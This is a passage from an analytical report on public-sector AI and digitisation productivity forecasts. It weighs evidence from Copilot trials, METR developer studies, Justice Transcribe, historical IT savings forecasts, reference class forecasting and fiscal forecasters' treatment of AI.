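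The published estimate is a saving of 19 minutes a day on routine tasks. The figure was 10 to 12 minutes until the last two steps of the analysis, and rose to 19 when the evaluators adjusted for how interested each person was in AI. They explained that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on such tasks anyway, for example by polishing their emails, so a simple comparison understates the time the tool saves them.

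That may be right, but the department asked users about their interest in AI after they had spent months with Copilot, so their answers may partly reflect how much they liked it. The evaluators chose the full model in advance, so they didn't pick the larger number after seeing the results. Even so, a range of 10 to 19 minutes describes the evidence better than 19 alone.

It is also unclear what the 19 minutes measures. The evaluators published separate estimates for eight tasks, from 9 minutes for summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information. These average 19, so the headline figure appears to be a saving per task rather than a daily total. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, more than a third of a working day, which is hard to believe. When the department asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them, their answers came to about 37 minutes a day by GDS's midpoint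 method. The comparison is good evidence that users reported spending less time on routine work, but it doesn't give a figure in minutes that could be used in a budget.

Its evidence on how people used the time they saved is more useful. Of the users who saved time, 89% said they spent it on other work, and around 60% used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. Some took breaks they had previously skipped.

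### The Australian trial

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) describes an earlier six-month trial by the Australian government, which distributed about 5,765 licences across 56 agencies to staff who had volunteered. Participants estimated that they saved around an hour a day when summarising, writing first drafts and searching for information. But only a third of them used Copilot daily, so the typical participant can't have saved an hour on a typical day.

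Unlike the British survey, this one recorded some lost time. Up to 7% of participants said Copilot made certain activities take longer, and the agency found that checking and correcting its output cancelled some of the savings. About 40% said they had moved time to higher-value work, such as planning or mentoring.

Side by side, the four Copilot trials look like this:

| Trial | Sample | Comparison group | Measure | Result |
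|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 licences, 7,115 survey answers | None | Users' estimates in bands | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, 300 diaries | 5 non-users in timed tasks | Diaries and timed tasks | Savings on most tasks, no robust evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences, 1,716 survey answers | 2,535 non-users, not randomly chosen | Reported time on eight tasks | 19 minutes, or 10–12 with fewer controls |
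| Digital Transformation Agency | About 5,765 licences, 831 answers to the final survey | None | Users' estimates | Around an hour a day on three kinds of task |

### Why people misjudge the time they save

To say how much time a tool saved, a user has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. Software developers are bad at this, even though estimating how long tasks will take is part of their job.

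*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by researchers at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose for each task whether the developers could use AI.

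For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes. After the study, they believed AI had cut it to 80 minutes, but it had actually increased it to 119.

The study was small, and its setting was unusual. A developer who knows a large project well has less to gain from an assistant than an official reading an unfamiliar 60-page report. Timed trials elsewhere have found savings. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues had 96 Google engineers do the same complex task, some with AI features and some without. Those with AI were about 21% faster, although the margin of error was wide and the researchers worked for Google.

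AI has also improved since METR's first trial. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers 4% faster. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero, but METR thinks the true gains are probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment, which could require developers to work without it.

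Self-reports rose much faster than measured results. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast. An 18% cut in time makes someone about 1.2 times as fast. The survey and the measured results cover different people, so the gap does not measure exaggeration precisely. But METR's staff gave lower estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work than any other group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they knew about the earlier trial.

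Office surveys also introduce errors. The Department for Work and Pensions noted that people who wanted to keep their licences might have overstated the time they saved. GDS's scale had no option for losing time, a flaw Parker had warned about in other studies, but this probably made little difference. If the 17% who saw no clear saving had each lost ten minutes a day, the average would fall only from 26 minutes to about 24. Surveying the wrong people, or asking people to guess, can change the result much more.

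### A randomised test of office tasks

The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* reports a pilot that timed participants instead of relying on self-reports. Researchers recruited 500 people online and gave each of them one of four kinds of task found in many occupations, such as planning work or interpreting information for others. They allowed a random half to use a language model from early 2025. They scored the results mostly with AI graders, which they had checked against human graders.

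People with AI scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. If both averages are right, they took about a fifth less time, but the sample was too small for the institute to find a statistically significant difference in time.

AI improved quality by more than a fifth on a monitoring task and on a technical drafting task without making people faster. It cut the time needed to interpret information for others by 42% and left quality unchanged. It made no measurable difference to planning, the most open-ended task. A survey of time savings alone would have missed the quality gains on the first two tasks.

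The participants were not civil servants, and they worked on tasks designed for people with no special knowledge, so the pilot can't show how much faster a particular office would run. It is still useful to forecasters because access to AI was assigned at random, so enthusiasm for the tool doesn't explain the result.

### The assumed ten minutes in probation

Probation officers supervise offenders in the community and must write up each meeting. The Ministry of Justice built a tool called Justice Transcribe that records the conversation and drafts the notes. The National Audit Office's October 2026 case study, *Productivity improvement*, presents it as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News reports in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* that the tool could save 450,000 staff hours a year. At 1,600 hours a year per person, that is about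 280 full-time posts.

The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) describes the 450,000 hours as a modelled estimate, "not a measure of observed time saved", based on assumptions about adoption, the number of meetings and the time saved in each one. The figure can look audited when it appears beside an audit office's name.

The ministry's counts, released in June and August, show that officers had used the tool in over 800,000 meetings by 2 June 2026 and over 1.2 million by 29 July. At that pace, they would use it in about 2.5 million meetings a year. The ministry assumes that the tool saves ten minutes a meeting, which would give over 400,000 hours a year, so use is close to the level the forecast requires.

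The weak part of the estimate is the assumed saving of ten minutes per meeting, which the Ministry of Justice calls "a broad operational assumption" that doesn't allow for the length of the meeting or the quality of the summary. If the true figure were five minutes, the annual saving would be half as large for the same number of meetings.

The ministry has already started to drop the caveats. It told Parliament that the first 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, and has since said that the tool "has saved" more than 160,000 hours, as Solicitor News reported in *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised*.

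Some evidence does support a substantial saving. The Ministry of Justice reported a 75% cut in note-taking time in its early pilots. If officers previously spent about 13 minutes writing up each meeting, that cut would save them the assumed ten minutes. The ministry could have checked this easily by timing officers in areas that didn't yet have the tool, but it gave the tool to all probation officers in February and March 2026, so there was no longer a group to compare them with.

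Counting the minutes saved also leaves out what happens to the notes afterwards. In *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, Hilborne (2026) reported a warning that AI transcription in social work, where councils use similar tools, is "impacting the integrity of written documents" and creates significant risks for family courts. Probation staff said their records had improved, so the risk may depend on the tool and how carefully people check its output.

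### From minutes to money

Twenty-six minutes is 5.9% of the roughly 7.4 hours (444 minutes) that a full-time British official works each day. For an official who costs £40,000 a year, that time is worth about £2,340 a year.

Two deductions bring the figure down. The true saving may be smaller than people report, and not all of the freed time becomes extra output. Assume, for illustration, that each of these halves the figure:

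| | Minutes a day | Share of the day | Value per official | Equivalent posts per 1,000 officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 26 | 5.9% | £2,340 | 59 |
| True saving is half | 13 | 2.9% | £1,170 | 29 |
| Half of that becomes output | 6.5 | 1.5% | £590 | 15 |

Both halvings are plausible, though nobody has measured either. Thirteen minutes is close to what the Department for Work and Pensions found before it adjusted for interest in AI. The second halving accounts for time spent on breaks, on polishing work that was already good enough, or on waiting for someone else. For example, a caseworker who drafts decisions 6% faster doesn't close more cases if each one still waits a week for a manager's signature.

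Even the saving in the bottom row, six and a half minutes a day, can justify the purchase. That is about 32 minutes a week, and a Copilot licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to an Australian Treasury evaluation reported by iTnews in *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. Training and time spent checking would narrow the margin, and prices and salaries differ in Britain, but the software is cheap enough relative to salaries that a small saving can cover its cost.

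That is a much lower bar than the national forecasts set. If every public sector worker in Britain, including nurses and teachers, saved 26 minutes a day, the time would be worth about £14 billion on a wage bill of £240 billion, or £3.5 billion after the two deductions. Even the larger figure is under half of the £36 billion that the government attributes to simplifying and automating work. The £36 billion also covers redesigned services and other software, so the Copilot trial can neither support nor refute it.

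None of the amounts in the table is cash, because the 15 posts are really a few minutes at each of 1,000 desks.

### Does the saved time show up in hours, pay or headcount?

If AI assistants were saving large amounts of time across an economy, the effect should eventually appear in payroll records. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard looked for it in Denmark in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of each person's hours and earnings. The workers came from 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including office clerks and teachers.

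Chatbots had made no detectable difference to either, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working hours, or 13 minutes of a 7.4-hour day, which is half the British figure.

This is good evidence that employers had not turned the saved time into shorter hours or higher pay, but weaker evidence about output. A clerk on a fixed salary and a 37-hour contract records the same hours however fast they write letters, and may produce more in that time. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, when many people had only just begun to use chatbots.

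Later evidence on headcount is consistent with this. AI News (2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, run by economists from institutions including the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. More than 90% of firms reported no change in staff numbers from AI over the previous three years.

In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye (2026) report from an eight-month study that AI tools raised productivity sharply but also brought mental fatigue and unsustainable hours. In the public sector, gains of that kind may lead to sick leave and resignations, which surveys of minutes saved would not count.

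### The case for larger gains

The most obvious reason to expect larger savings than the Copilot trials found is that they tested AI from 2024. Later models have reduced many of the weaknesses that users described then, such as poor data analysis and invented facts. Better accuracy increases the net saving by cutting the time people spend checking. If a summary saves 20 minutes of reading and takes 8 minutes to check, the user gains 12 minutes. If a more reliable model cuts checking to 3 minutes, the user gains 17, over 40% more.

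Narrow tools may also save more time than the averages suggest. An average across all of an official's tasks hides the few where AI helps a great deal, and a department can build or buy a tool for just those. Justice Transcribe, for example, does one job that probation officers do several times a day. If it does save ten minutes a meeting, an officer with three meetings a day gains 30 minutes, more than the average Copilot user reported saving across all their work. The largest effects in the timed studies were also on specific tasks, namely summarising long reports at the Department for Business and Trade and interpreting information in the AI Security Institute's pilot.

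The biggest potential change is the move from assistants to agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An assistant might help a caseworker write a decision letter, while an agent could read the application, look up the records, apply the rules and draft a decision for the caseworker to approve. Agents could therefore save time across most of the case rather than only in its last fifteen minutes.

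Much larger gains have been estimated in software development. Epoch AI, a research group, examined 7,524 changes made between April 2025 and June 2026 to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It asked three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that the models estimated would have taken more than 24 hours. These times were not measured, and people who build a coding agent are presumably unusually good at using one. Even with a heavy discount, the gain on those days is far larger than any the Copilot trials recorded.

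It is unclear whether government offices can match this. A developer can immediately test whether an agent's code runs, but a wrong benefit decision may be discovered only on appeal. There is also little controlled evidence on agents in ordinary workplaces. In February 2026, Harvard Business School researchers registered a trial with a large company, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (2026), which the registry lists as still in development. No government appears to have published a timed trial of agents in its own offices.

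A randomised trial need not cost much. In 2024 the Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its Copilot licences to randomly chosen staff. It could have turned this into a trial by randomly choosing another 300 staff to go without licences and timing both groups on the same work.

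## Which forecasting methods held up

A trial can test one assumption in a forecast, such as how many minutes an AI assistant saves. Comparing older forecasts with outcomes can test whole methods, because most of their target dates have passed and the AI forecasts reuse much of the same arithmetic. In the table, "cannot be scored" means that nobody measured the outcome, or that the only measurement covers something other than what was forecast.

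| Forecast | Made by, and for whom | Method | Horizon | Measured result | Realisation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 million online submissions a year to US governments | Forrester | Interviews with officials | 2006 | More than 80 million electronic returns at the IRS | Cannot be scored: one agency only |
| $81 billion a year from electronic health records | RAND, for five companies that included Cerner | Published savings scaled up | 15 years from 2004 | No saving on that scale in studies that compare providers | Cannot be scored |
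| 70% of hospitals and 90% of doctors with electronic records | Congressional Budget Office, for Congress | Likely effect of a law | 2019 | 96% and 80% in 2017 | 137% and 89% |
| €250 billion a year from data in European governments | McKinsey | Top-down | 2021 | €25–50 billion by 2016, McKinsey's estimate | 10–20% at the halfway point, unaudited |
| £1.7–1.8 billion a year from online services | Cabinet Office, in-house | Cost per transaction | After 2015 | Auditors found little evidence of the expected savings | Cannot be scored |
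| £4.4 billion a year for health and care in England | PwC, for the health secretary | Savings added up action by action | 2018, Hunt's paperless target | Nobody tracked it | Cannot be scored |
| 25 million users of GOV.UK Verify | Government Digital Service, in-house | Business case | April 2020 | 5.4 million, on the 2018 trend | 22% |
| £873 million of benefits from Verify | Government Digital Service, in-house | Business case | 2016–17 to 2019–20 | £217 million, the service's revised estimate | Cannot be scored: one estimate against another |
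| 861,000 fewer public sector posts | Deloitte, with Reform | Occupation scores | 2030 | About 900,000 more staff by 2026 | Not yet due |
| 248,860 fewer administrative posts | Reform | Occupation scores | 2027–2032 | Junior civil service posts down 14% by 2025 | Not yet due |
| 634 million hours a year freed in US agencies | Deloitte | Task ratings | 2022–2024 | 1.5 million hours from one kind of automation | Cannot be scored: 0.2% on a partial count |
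| €6 billion a year from linked German registers | McKinsey, for the Normenkontrollrat | Hours per step of each application | No date | The linked system did not exist by the end of 2025 | Cannot be scored |
| £10 billion a year from AI | Tony Blair Institute | Task ratings by GPT-4 | 2029 | None yet | Not yet due |
| £38 billion a year from generative AI | Public First, for Google Cloud | Working-time diaries and task ratings | 2030 | None yet | Not yet due |
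| £45 billion a year from full digitisation | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in-house | Civil service estimate scaled up | No date | None yet | Cannot be scored |

Twelve of the 15 rows contain forecasts of money, hours or posts. No outsider measured a result comparable enough to any of those 12 forecasts to give a full realisation rate. The realisation rates that compare like with like are all for numbers of users.

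Most of the forecasters began with reasonable evidence about something narrow, such as one hospital, 17 online services or a list of tasks. They then multiplied the result by a very large public sector total, the step with the least evidence behind it. They differed more in how much of their working they published. RAND, the Cabinet Office and Reform published enough for a critic to find the faulty step, but Deloitte in 2016 did not.

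### Savings: was any estimate of potential close?

As far as anyone can tell, none of the potential savings estimated in the table came close to being achieved. The highest reported share achieved for any estimate is 10–20%, which is McKinsey's own figure. RAND's estimate had the best chance of coming true because nearly all American hospitals adopted electronic records, but studies have not found savings on that scale.

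Forecasts for single agencies held up better. Britain's driving agency and the American tax authority both handled huge numbers of one standard transaction, and their managers removed the old process or the jobs attached to it.

Bottom-up estimates were easier to learn from than top-down ones because readers could dispute specific assumptions, such as the cost of a phone booking or whether all of that cost disappears when the caller goes online. McKinsey's estimate of a 15–20% saving across all European administration is much harder to dispute because no office's records would settle it. But there is no sign that bottom-up estimates were more accurate. The Cabinet Office tried both methods in 2012 and got almost the same answer, and nobody could confirm either.

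Ratings of occupations and tasks were fairly good guides to what software could do and poor guides to staffing.

### Use: easier to check, not clearly easier to predict

Forecasts of how many people will use a system ought to be more accurate than forecasts of cash savings, because they involve only one uncertain quantity. Cash savings depend on at least three: how many people use the system, how much each use saves, and how much of that saving is taken out of the budget. If each turns out at 70% of what the forecaster expected, the cash saving is about 34% of the forecast.

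The Congressional Budget Office's ten-year forecast of electronic health record adoption was 26 percentage points too low for hospitals and 10 too high for doctors, which is respectable over that period. The Government Digital Service expected more than four times as many Verify users as it was on course to get. The Congressional Budget Office seems to have done better because it knew that users would have a reason to join. Congress was about to pay hospitals to adopt the records and penalise those that didn't, whereas no one had required British departments to use Verify.

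Errors in forecasts of use show up early. By April 2016, four years before the target date, Verify had fewer than half its expected users, but it was still too early to detect an error in the forecast savings.

### Independent forecasts of likely effect

The Congressional Budget Office's forecast was the most accurate in the table and the only one from a body that had nothing to gain from a high number. The office predicted that the law would cut health care costs by about 0.3%, which fits the later studies far better than RAND's 4%.

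This is only one case, so it is weak evidence. A forecaster who predicted no savings from anything would also score well on this table, because most projects disappoint, but would have missed the gains in tax and driving tests. The office deserves credit mainly for its reasoning, which allowed for existing adoption, failed projects and doctors' financial incentives.

A forecast of likely effects can still be unreliable. Verify's business cases forecast likely effects, with dates and costs, but they came from officials who needed the project to continue.

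### Forecasting from past projects

Most of the forecasters in the table reasoned from the details of a technology and the work it would change. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster instead collects the recorded results of similar finished projects and predicts that the new one will turn out much as they did.

Suppose a department expects a new case system to save £10 million a year. It finds ten comparable systems, which delivered 0%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 90% and 110% of their forecast savings. The average is 41%, so the department should expect £4.1 million. If ministers want a figure they have a four-in-five chance of reaching, that figure is £1 million, because eight of the ten systems delivered at least 10%.

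The technique came from research on transport, according to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016). On average, rail projects had cost 45% more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more. Planners in Britain, Denmark, Hong Kong and elsewhere have since used the technique for very large projects. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics, called it "the single most important piece of advice" for making forecasts more accurate.

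Recorded results for government IT are mostly about cost. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) examined 1,355 public sector projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project finished on budget and took 24% longer than planned. But 18% of projects went more than 25% over budget, and the typical overrun in that group was 130%. The share of projects this far over budget was 21% for e-government, 23% for office systems and 41% for data management, the kinds of project behind most forecasts in the table.

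*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in a larger sample. The median public project cost exactly what its planners had estimated, but the average cost was 2.1 times the estimate. For example, if ten projects have budgets of £10 million each, and nine cost £10 million while one costs £120 million, the typical project is on budget but the programme costs £210 million instead of £100 million. An official who remembers the nine good projects will find warnings of overruns hard to believe. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues) compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that its cost risk was worse.

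These samples are not random, and their flaws pull in different directions:

- **Audited projects.** Some of the 1,355 came from reports by auditors, who tend to look at projects in trouble. The rest came from requests to 26 American federal departments and from public bodies' own documents. McKinsey supported the research.
- **Willing firms.** For the 2022 study, 29 of the 367 firms that the researchers approached agreed to share data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that firms which keep good records and share them probably run better projects than the rest.
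- **Cancelled projects.** The 2022 sample leaves them out, because organisations rarely record what they finally cost.
- **Unfinished projects.** In an earlier sample, Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, treated a federal project as finished once it had spent 90% of its budget, so they could miss any overrun that came later.

### What is known about benefits

A forecast saving depends on benefits as well as costs. The most quoted figure for benefits comes from *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value*, a 2012 McKinsey article by Bloch, Blumberg and Laartz. Working with Oxford, McKinsey found that IT projects with budgets above $15 million ran 45% over budget and delivered 56% less value than predicted.

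That figure covers all industries, not just government, and its breakdown is odd. The shortfall was 17% for software projects and 133% for other IT projects, which means the average non-software project left its owner worse off. Software would have to make up about 9% of the total to produce the overall cost overrun of 45% from overruns of 66% for software and 43% for the rest, but two-thirds of the total to produce the overall benefits shortfall of 56%. McKinsey must have drawn the benefits figure from a different mix of projects or weighted it differently.

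A later update, McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, covers more than 6,000 projects of all sizes and gives an average shortfall of 39%. It also reports that virtually none of the public sector projects had measured their benefits after completion, so in practice the 39% is a figure for private companies. Governments have no comparable record, and this gap also appears outside McKinsey's database. Brink News' *High-Tech Government Projects Struggle to Justify Investment* reports that most OECD countries could account for no more than 25% of the direct financial benefits of their large IT projects.

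The update's claim that only one project in 200 meets its budget, schedule and benefits should be treated with caution. McKinsey reports that 59% of projects met their budgets, 47% met their schedules and about 7% met both. If these figures cover the same projects, the overlap is close to its minimum of 6%, and nearly every project that kept to its budget was late. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that projects over budget are usually late as well, so the percentages probably describe different groups of projects. McKinsey also sells help with troubled projects, so it benefits from reporting a high failure rate as much as from forecasting large gains.

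Even this imperfect record would have improved the Verify forecast. Applying a shortfall of 39–56% would have cut the expected benefits from £2.5 billion to between £1.1 billion and £1.5 billion. The Government Digital Service later put them at £366 million, so the corrected forecast would still have been three to four times that figure. One likely reason is that abandoned projects like Verify seldom appear in the databases.

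None of the forecasters in the table used reference class forecasting, so the cases can't show that it beats the other methods. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite a review of 15 studies of software estimates that found no conclusive evidence that formal models did better than experts. The argument for reference class forecasting here is that it corrects for what these forecasters left out.

### Why the forecasts ran high

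Commercial incentive explains some of the wording, as in Deloitte's brochure, but not the size of the errors, because governments' own forecasts missed too. Neither the Verify forecasts nor the Cabinet Office's £1.7 billion had a supplier behind them.

The cost data support the same conclusion. American agencies supplied most of the public sector estimates in the 2022 sample and presented them as the most likely outcome. Even so, their average overrun was larger than that of private firms, whose projects cost 1.4 times the estimate.

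A broader version of the incentive explanation still holds, because officials who need approval for a project also gain from a high estimate. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that planners may believe their own plan because they never look at other projects, or may skew the figures under political pressure. Outsiders cannot easily tell which has happened, and the unchanged forecast of 25 million Verify users is consistent with either.

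Selective evidence did at least as much damage, since RAND, PwC and Reform all generalised from favourable cases. A May 2026 Ada Lovelace Institute briefing on AI productivity claims in the British public sector also found "recurring weaknesses" in the evidence (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). Most of the studies focus narrowly on time or cost savings (Eichler, 2026, *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*). Researchers tend to overlook service quality, staff wellbeing, fairness between groups and implementation costs, according to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*.

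Those omissions can bias an estimate in either direction. Leaving out the cost of implementation makes AI look better than it is, while leaving out quality can make it look worse, as the AI Security Institute's pilot showed. The Ada Lovelace Institute is concerned about how such studies are used, because a single estimate can steer decisions worth billions of pounds and fix a choice of technology for years.

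The most damaging omission in the older forecasts was organisational change, such as new payment rules for American doctors or linked registers in Germany. McKinsey's *Public-sector digitization* reports that public IT projects that required changes in how people work were six times as likely to run over budget as similar private ones. Across all IT projects the difference is much smaller, with nearly one in two public projects and about one in three private ones running over budget. Governments seem to struggle most with projects that change how people work, which is also where the forecasters expected the savings.

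Saving time seldom leads to a smaller budget. McKinsey's German study did not propose using the saved time to cut budgets, and most people who saved time in the Department for Work and Pensions' Copilot trial spent it on other work.

### The Gershon audit: measured savings can be wrong too

The measured gains used to calculate a realisation rate may be no more reliable than the forecast. Britain's best evidence on this comes from the efficiency programme that followed Sir Peter Gershon's 2004 review. Departments had to find £21.5 billion of annual gains by March 2008. By September 2006 they had reported £13.3 billion, or 62% of the target.

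The National Audit Office's *The Efficiency Programme* (2007) sorted that sum by how far the auditors trusted it:

| Auditors' judgement | Amount | Share of reported gains |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly represents efficiencies made | £3.5 billion | 26% |
| Represents efficiency, with measurement problems | £6.7 billion | 51% |
| May be efficiency, but not shown or possibly substantially wrong | £3.1 billion | 23% |

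The programme had reached 16%, 47% or 62% of its target, depending on which rows one accepts. All three figures are defensible, and they would lead to very different verdicts on the original review. Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, told people not to bet their house on the government's figure, according to Public Finance's *Efficiency gains still not backed by facts* (2007).

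The target's design made matters worse. It left out most investment costs and counted non-cashable gains, as the National Audit Office (2006) had noted. Departments could also report savings before deducting extra running costs. A department that saved £10 million a year with a system that cost £4 million a year to run could report the full £10 million.

Poor measurement can lead to gains being understated as well as overstated, and the auditors thought that departments might be understating some. The many "cannot be scored" entries in the table therefore do not mean that there were no gains. The auditors gave substantial assurance on the reported job cuts at the two departments they examined, which had sound records and a consistent definition of headcount. Headcount figures held up better than financial ones, as they did among the forecasts.

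### Does AI break the pattern?

A serious objection to judging AI forecasts by this record is that AI is improving quickly, whereas an electronic form can do much the same in its tenth year as in its first. A rating of what AI can do may therefore be out of date before a government has acted on it.

The best evidence for this comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including architectural designs, videos and data analyses. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The agents got the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% in November 2026, a result Anthropic released with *Introducing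 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The Tony Blair Institute's estimate relies on GPT-4's 2024 assessment of what was possible, and BCG counted only what AI could already do, so both may have underestimated the technology's potential. The index does not measure government work, though. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve dealing with people, and every project came with complete instructions, whereas benefits officers often spend hours getting missing information from applicants.

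In the earlier example, BCG's formula gave a gain of 2.0% after ten years, with a 68-point rise in adoption. If much better technology doubled both the uplift and the exposure, the gain would be 8.2%. But if adoption of that technology rose by only 10 points, the gain would be 1.2%, less than the original forecast.

The disagreement is therefore about adoption, where the optimists have a better argument than capability scores. Many earlier projects stalled because old systems could not exchange data. An AI agent could read a Pension Credit form and type the details into each old system, as a caseworker does now, without anyone replacing the systems. American agencies tried a simpler version of this with robotic process automation, but it freed few hours. An agent that follows written instructions and handles exceptions might do far more of the work, which would greatly reduce one of the largest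 obstacles in the older cases.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how quickly it has effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written.

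Their article announces a new research organisation and sets out its founding beliefs, so it offers more argument than evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor had published earlier with the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar case and argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. That looks too slow for some parts of government. Nearly all American hospitals adopted electronic records within several years once Congress paid them to. But savings did not follow nearly as quickly, which supports the more important half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that organisations can install a tool quickly and still take years to change what they do with it.

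The economic data so far show little sign of a break in the trend. McKinsey's *The new productivity paradox* finds it unlikely that AI explains the recent growth in British productivity, most of which came from sectors that use little AI. McKinsey sells advice on AI, so it had no commercial reason to understate the effect. However, the data cover the past year, and agents that can score 41% on the Remote Labor Index are only weeks old.

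The current forecasts may therefore contain two errors in opposite directions. Forecasters who relied on ratings from 2024 have probably underestimated what AI will be able to do by 2030 and overestimated how soon governments will reorganise around it. In the older cases, the forecasts failed even though the technology mostly worked. Anyone who expects AI forecasts to do better has to show that AI changes how offices adopt tools or what they do with freed time, and higher capability scores are not evidence of either. Stronger evidence would be an agency using AI agents that closes more cases per official for several years than a similar agency without them. No government appears to have published such a comparison.

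## How much weight a forecast should get in budgets and strategy

Finance ministries have to set budgets before anyone can run such a comparison. In 2025 the British Treasury had to decide how to treat an estimate by government officials that full digitisation could bring benefits of £45 billion a year. In April a peer asked whether the Spring Statement or the official fiscal forecast published in March included the money. Lord Livermore, a Treasury minister, did not say whether the forecast included any of it. According to Parallel Parliament, he replied that the figure represented long-term potential benefits and that judging the fiscal effect of policy was a matter for the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that produces the forecast.

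In June an MP asked why the Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years, had left out the £45 billion. Darren Jones, then chief secretary to the Treasury, again called it a long-term estimate of potential, according to Parallel Parliament. He pointed instead to a commitment that every department would make savings and efficiencies of at least 5% by 2028–29. City AM's *Spending Review* put these savings at up to £13.8 billion, less than a third of £45 billion. Unlike the £45 billion, they had a deadline, and each department had agreed its own target.

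### How fiscal forecasters count AI

The OBR includes AI in its forecast, but as a small effect on the whole economy. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, assumes that AI will raise productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points a year by the medium term, and calls the scale and timing "highly uncertain". The government's estimate was 0.4 to 1.3 points, though it also counted investment in data. Departmental spending in the OBR's forecast follows the government's plans, so the AI assumption affects the public finances mainly through tax receipts.

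Even 0.2 points of productivity growth matters to a chancellor. The OBR calculated in 2025 that if productivity growth were 0.5 points lower than forecast, borrowing could be about £40 billion higher by 2030–31. Scaling that down, borrowing could be up to £16 billion higher if AI added nothing, though the figure would probably be lower because the forecast boost builds up gradually. The government expects to meet its main fiscal rule in 2029–30 by £15 billion.

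The OBR has also looked for signs of AI's effect in the productivity data. By September 2026, 30% of British businesses used some form of AI, twice the share of two years earlier. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, faster than before the pandemic. But growth also picked up in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably matters less so far. In public administration and defence, it slowed from 2.7% to 1.5%.

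Official statistics may be too imprecise to show an AI effect as small as the one the OBR expects. In September 2026 the ONS published a new method of counting hours worked, which raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%. That revision of 0.6 percentage points is three times the OBR's allowance for AI.

The OBR is not optimistic overall, despite enthusiasm for AI. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of productivity growth to 1% or less in every year (Moore, *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*). Its latest forecast is only slightly higher, reaching 1.1% in 2031.

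The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has also started to include AI in its economic forecasts. In January 2026, CBO (2026) named generative AI among the influences supporting American growth of 1.8% a year in 2027 and 2028. In February, CBO (2026) included faster productivity growth from wider AI use in its longer projections. According to *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* (2026), a memo from the American think tank Third Way, CBO's forecast of average growth rose from 1.6% a year to 1.8%, and its previous report had not highlighted generative AI. AI accounts for only part of the increase, because a tax and spending law passed in 2025 also raised the forecast.

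### The optimism-bias adjustment

A department that wants money for a particular AI project has to make its own forecast. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising spending proposals, requires officials to correct that forecast for optimism bias from the start by raising the estimated cost and duration and lowering the estimated benefits. The size of each correction should come from the average error in past forecasts for similar projects, which makes this a simple form of reference class forecasting.

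Departments without such records can use the Treasury's generic percentages. For equipment and development projects, which include software, HM Treasury's *Optimism bias* gives ranges of 10–200% to add to capital costs and 10–54% to add to duration.

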